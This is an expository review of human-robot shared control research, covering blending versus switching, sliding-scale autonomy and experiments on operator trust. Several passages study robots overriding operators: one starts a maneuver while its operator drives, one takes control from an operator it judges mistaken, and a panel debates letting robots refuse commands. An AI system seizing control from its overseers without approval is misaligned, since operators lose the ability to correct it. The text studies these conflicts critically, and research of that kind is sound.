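Here too, the robot always had the correct target. The researchers had also programmed it to move faster than a human expert, setting its time for the hardest reach at 1.2 seconds. It would probably have beaten the blend on its own, but the experiment didn't test that. The results show that a good robot helps more as its share of control grows, but not that a blend is better than either the human or the robot alone.

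The workload results offer some support for intermediate levels. On the harder targets, participants reported no clear difference in workload between robot shares of 0.4 and 0.8, although they were still faster with the larger share. An operator who wants to keep more control might therefore get much of the reduction in workload from a moderate share. One reason to want more control is that Collier and colleagues found people felt less in control when the robot's share was larger.

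None of these experiments compares blending with switching on the same task. There is evidence that switching can outperform either the operator or the robot alone when they struggle at different times, and that people perform better when blending gives them help from a robot that is already right. A direct test would need a task in which the operator and the robot each have information the other lacks, both at the same moment, and would compare blending, switching, teleoperation and full autonomy as separate conditions.

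### The "fight" for control

Bruemmer, Few and colleagues warned in *How to Trust Robots Further than We Can Throw Them* that sharing control is not always a good idea. The paper was the text for a 2004 conference panel that included Yanco. Experiments at the Idaho laboratory had found that sharing control could improve performance, but also that distrust could lead to a "fight" for control. Bruemmer also described the opposite failure, in which many users readily gave up control even when the robot was doing badly and needed help.

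One such conflict began when the robot got stuck. In shared mode, it automatically started a maneuver to free itself while the operator was still trying to drive. Bruemmer and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had changed the software so that the robot asked for permission first.

Switching systems can have the same trouble. Chiou and colleagues (2019) built software that compared the robot's speed toward its goal with that of an ideal planner. When the robot fell too far behind, the software switched control from the operator to the autonomous driving system, or the reverse. The first version switched too often to be practical. In simulation, a revised version improved driving and reduced workload compared with leaving all the switching to the operator, but in tests with a real robot, conflict between the operator and the software remained a major problem.

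Blending can hide a conflict between the operator and the robot, whereas in a switching system the operator can at least detect it, because control visibly passes from one to the other. Blending also makes it harder for the robot to ask permission, because the robot contributes to every command and there may be no distinct maneuver to ask about.

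## Who sets the balance, and whether operators trust the robot appropriately

An operator's share of the command is separate from the authority to set that share. Suppose one operator contributes a quarter of the speed command and can raise that share at any time, while another contributes three quarters but software can cut that share without the operator's approval. The second operator has more influence on the robot's next movement, but the first has more control over the run as a whole.

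In the 2005 system, the human set every value. Desai and Yanco also wanted the robot to be able to change the values, which would make the system mixed-initiative.

### Handing over control gradually

Yanco and Desai argue that a sliding scale could help an operator who would otherwise have to take over suddenly from a robot with fixed modes. The robot could lower its own share of control gradually, so she would start steering while it still did part of the work and would have time to regain situation awareness before the driving depended entirely on her.

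The weighted average partly supports this argument. Suppose the robot starts with the whole share, commands a forward speed of 0.4 and a turn of 0.5 to get around the chair, and then reduces its share steadily to zero over ten seconds. If the operator hasn't touched the gamepad, her command is zero, so the result is the robot's command multiplied by its remaining share. After five seconds, the forward speed is 0.2 and the turn is 0.25. As long as the robot's command stays the same, both shrink in proportion, so the robot follows the same curve as it slows to a halt. If the operator instead pushes straight ahead without having noticed the chair, her mistake has only a small effect at first, and she may see the chair in time.

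But the robot keeps some control for those ten seconds, even though it is handing over because it is driving badly. If a faulty sensor is making it turn toward the chair, a quick handover would be better. The right duration depends on whether the operator's ignorance or the robot's error is more dangerous, and a robot with a faulty sensor may be unable to detect which.

The robot must also detect the problem with ten seconds to spare. Yanco later joined a project on robot self-assessment. Her lecture slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, describe it as covering past, current and future performance, with output ranging from a yes or no to an explanation. A gradual handover requires the robot to assess its future performance, because a robot that detects only failures that have already happened can't warn its operator in advance.

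For a 2007 master's thesis, Desai built a system in which the robot could change the balance. The robot could also take some control away from an operator who was making mistakes. This needs a different justification from gradual handover, which makes sense when the operator lacks information and needs time to get it. To justify taking control, the robot must have better information than the operator and be able to tell a mistake from an intention it has not inferred. Such a robot would have been right to resist the operator who drove through the Plexiglas, but wrong to resist one pushing past a hanging blind that its sensors registered as a wall.

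Roboticists disagreed about how far a robot should be able to resist commands. In their text for the 2004 panel, Bruemmer and colleagues expected some panelists to defend a robot's ability to refuse dangerous or futile commands, provided the user understood the robot well. They expected others to argue that robots should always be subservient. Mark Swinson of the US Army Research Office took an intermediate view of bomb disposal, where robots were hard to teleoperate but not trustworthy enough to work alone. He wanted the level of autonomy to shift during the task, with the human keeping control and assigning responsibilities to the robot. He expected this to build operators' confidence in the robot gradually.

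A robot that changes its own share of control can also conflict with its operator, as Chiou and colleagues found when their software could switch control. With blending, the operator may not notice that her share has changed, and then she can't object.

### Authority that operators do not use

If the operator keeps the authority to set the balance, the result depends on how well she judges the robot. Her trust is appropriate when it matches what the robot can do, which can change during a run. In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) describe the ideal for shared control as trust that follows the robot's performance in real time, which limits both overtrust and undertrust.

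In *Creating Trustworthy Robots*, Desai, Stubbs and colleagues (2009) describe a trained user, enthusiastic about the robot, who kept it in full autonomy for more than half of a run despite many collisions, though the user could have taken control at any time. This anecdote doesn't establish that trust was the cause, since someone may leave a robot in charge out of curiosity or because driving it is tiring. But it shows that training and the authority to intervene are not always enough to get a user to take over. Desai and colleagues also acknowledged that the effect of sliding scale autonomy on trust had "yet to be studied".

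Aaron Steinfeld, who worked with Desai and Yanco on trust, ran an experiment with other researchers that offers broader evidence of operators not using their authority. In the experiment, described in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012), twelve people walked beside a small robot as they drove it through mazes taped onto a tarp. A tablet on the robot showed recommended directions. An experimenter secretly chose the directions, which on some runs led to a long route, a dead end or an endless loop.

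The participants did all the driving and could ignore the robot's advice, but they followed all but 38 of its 514 directions. This figure somewhat overstates their obedience because the advice adapted to their new position after they left the recommended path. Still, all but one of those who received the most misleading advice on their second run followed it faithfully, although the mazes were simple enough to solve without help. The robot's advice largely determined the route, even though the human had full control by the measure used for blending. A wrong turn only wasted time, and people might check advice more carefully if it could lead to a collision.

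### What people say about control

In 2009, Desai, Stubbs and colleagues also surveyed attitudes to automation. They got 176 responses through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and nearly all respondents had driven a car. The survey compared six parking situations. In three, a person did the parking, either the respondent, a taxi driver, or another driver pulling into the next space. In the other three, a car parked itself, either a car next to the respondent's, the respondent's own car with an override available, or the respondent's own car without one.

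In the survey, 65% of respondents were most comfortable parking the car themselves, and 55% were least comfortable with a self-parking car they could not override. A respondent's own self-parking car does the same share of the driving with or without an override, at least until someone intervenes, so the two versions differ only in who has the final authority. This suggests that many people object to losing that authority, not just to letting a machine steer.

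But it doesn't show that people would use an override well, or at all. Stated comfort also doesn't measure safety, since a person can be comfortable parking badly themselves but uncomfortable with a car that parks perfectly. Few people had much experience with self-parking cars in 2009, and sitting in a car is quite different from driving a robot from another room.

Desai later asked people directly what would affect their trust in a robot. The results appear in a chapter by Yanco, Desai, Jill Drury and Steinfeld in Mittu, Sofge and colleagues' *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2016). People who had watched videos of robots in a hallway rated 17 possible influences on their trust, giving 386 valid responses. Reliability and predictability ranked among the top six, while situation awareness and past experience with the robot ranked in the bottom third. Experiments with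 operators produced rather different results.

### The slalom experiments

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues had participants drive a real robot through a slalom course. Participants had to finish quickly, avoid obstacles, pass each gate on the correct side and perform secondary tasks. They could switch between an autonomous mode, in which the robot drove itself, and a shared mode, in which they drove and the robot provided some protection against collisions.

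The researchers programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at some gates in autonomous mode. Reliability dropped early, in the middle or late in the run, at locations chosen in advance. After each wrong turn, a spoken warning gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. The workload was high enough that participants needed the autonomous mode to finish on time.

The drops affected participants' trust, when and how often they switched, and how they rated their own performance. But when the researchers analyzed many possible influences together, trust was more strongly related to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which people ranked reliability near the top. People may not know what affects their trust, or they may struggle to separate a robot's performance from their own while working with it.

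That second possibility matters particularly for blending. Every movement combines the operator's command with the robot's, so it is harder for the operator to work out which of them caused a wrong turn than it was in the slalom, where only one steered at a time and the operator could in principle tell.

Another problem is that participants usually fill in the trust questionnaire at the end of a run, when a robot that failed early may have been driving well for several minutes. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, therefore had participants report their trust during the run. These reports showed a loss of trust after early failures that the usual questionnaires had missed.

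They also found that trust had inertia, tending to persist when circumstances changed. Even with a finer scale, an operator who sets the robot's share of control according to her trust would therefore tend to adjust it too late, leaving the robot too much control after its driving got worse and too little after it recovered.

### Early failures and switching

It is less clear how early failures affect switching. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalyzed the 2012 data to look for signs of falling trust that a robot could detect without a questionnaire. They counted these switches between modes:

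| When reliability dropped | All switches | Switches after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 |
| Middle | 181 | 17 |
| Late | 94 | 11 |

They cite the team's main analysis as showing that participants took twice as long to switch away from autonomy after a drop in the middle as after an early one. But in their own analysis, they found that responses to warnings were slowest when the drop came early, and concluded that people took longer to recognize a drop near the start.

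These findings concern different sets of switches. The main analysis wasn't limited to switches that followed a warning, which make up only 39 of the 400 in the table. Most participants may have left autonomy quickly after early trouble because they saw the robot go wrong, while the few who switched only after a warning were slower to recognize the problem. This explanation is speculative, and 39 switches are too few to establish it. The experiments give stronger evidence that the timing of failures matters than that early failures make operators quicker or slower to take over.

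### More warnings, less trust and more autonomy

Among participants who switched after a warning, those who received more warnings before switching tended to trust the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spend more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42). They also tended to respond more slowly to the latest warning (0.475). The first two correlations are moderate, each accounting for less than a fifth of the variation.

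Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system fails repeatedly, users can't tell its failures from their own and accept whichever control method is easier. But cause and effect could also be reversed, with more time in autonomy producing the warnings and the warnings reducing trust. The robot's programmed wrong turns happened in autonomous mode, so a participant who stayed in that mode would hear more warnings. The count also reset to zero at every switch, so people who seldom switched could accumulate higher counts.

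How much an operator uses autonomy is a poor measure of how much she trusts it. An operator with too much to do may give the robot control because she can't manage otherwise. Software that treated her choice as approval could give even more control to a robot she already distrusted.

### Whether feedback helps

The 2013 real-time trust experiment also tested whether the robot should indicate its confidence in its own performance. Yanco's slides list 12 participants who drove without this feedback and 16 who had it. Of those 16, eight had "semantic" indicators and eight had "non-semantic" ones.

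According to the slides, feedback did not affect trust. It improved participants' control allocation (their choices of when to let the robot drive) but increased their workload and the amount of switching. The 2013 abstract also states that feedback changed control allocation independently of trust. However, the summary of the research award for this work, republished on Grantome, states that status feedback "can improve trust" while increasing workload.

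The slides and the abstract are better evidence about this experiment than the award summary, which covers 19 papers and doesn't identify the one behind its claim. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on trust. The participants without feedback were also older, averaging 37 years old, compared with 22 for those with feedback. Mason and colleagues found that older participants trusted robots less, so the age difference could have hidden an effect.

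The improvement in control allocation is arguably more important than the disagreement about trust. Feedback is meant to help the operator decide when the robot should drive, and it seems to have done that without changing how much she said she trusted the robot. Feedback also adds to the operator's workload, so Yanco recommends giving it only when the robot is failing. In a blended system, the robot may become gradually less reliable, so a designer would have to decide how bad its performance must be before the operator gets a message.

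### Trusting what the operator cannot see

Operators need to know about the robot's surroundings as well as get feedback about the robot itself. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013) ran two sets of experiments on this, reported in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*. Participants with poor situation awareness used autonomy more, but their performance fell even when the automation was working reliably.

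Using more autonomy may still have been sensible. An operator who can see little through the camera will probably drive badly, so the robot becomes the better driver by comparison even if its own ability is unchanged. According to the award summary, reducing situation awareness also increased trust. If the robot was no more capable than before, the increase in trust was not appropriate, although operators could still have been right to rely on the robot.

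This result complicates the argument for gradual handover. Operators who have lost track of the surroundings most need time to prepare, but they may also be the most inclined to leave the robot in charge. If the robot's share of control falls over ten seconds, they have time, but they also need a reason to prepare and a display that shows what is near the robot.

None of these experiments tested a sliding scale. Participants in the slalom studies had two modes and always switched between them themselves. The results show that operators often fail to match their use of autonomy to the robot's performance, but they don't show whether intermediate levels would make this problem better or worse.

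### Yanco's position

Yanco's views on trust draw partly on her work with a robotic wheelchair, whose mistakes can endanger the person riding in it. Bruemmer and colleagues' panel text summarizes her position in 2004. In one test, the wheelchair came close to the edge of a curb and turned away in time, but the person in it was very nervous and almost stopped it.

The wheelchair had worked correctly, but the user had no way of knowing that it would turn. Yanco concluded that the behavior of robots working near people may need to seem safe as well as be safe. Robots should show their status, explain their behavior and ask for help when they need it. Caregivers, medical staff and family members would have to trust the wheelchair too.

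However, a robot that seemed safe could lead people to trust it too much if its behavior looked more dependable than it was. David Bruemmer, who organized the panel, argued that a control system should help people understand it by showing its limitations as well as its strengths. In his experience, people found ways to use a faulty robot they understood but often refused to use a reliable one they didn't. Yanco similarly called for robots to explain themselves and ask for help.

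She also warned against burdening users with this information. Some wheelchair users can't speak, have poor sight or find precise hand movements difficult, so a robot that constantly asked questions could be unusable for them. She later advised limiting feedback to failures because of a similar concern about workload, this time based on an experiment.

In her slides, she leaves open whether ways of interacting with robots will always have to change as robots become more autonomous, or could reach a steady state. She also asks whether a robot could vouch for the capabilities of other robots or people. A robot would need to judge its operator's capabilities before it could justifiably take control.
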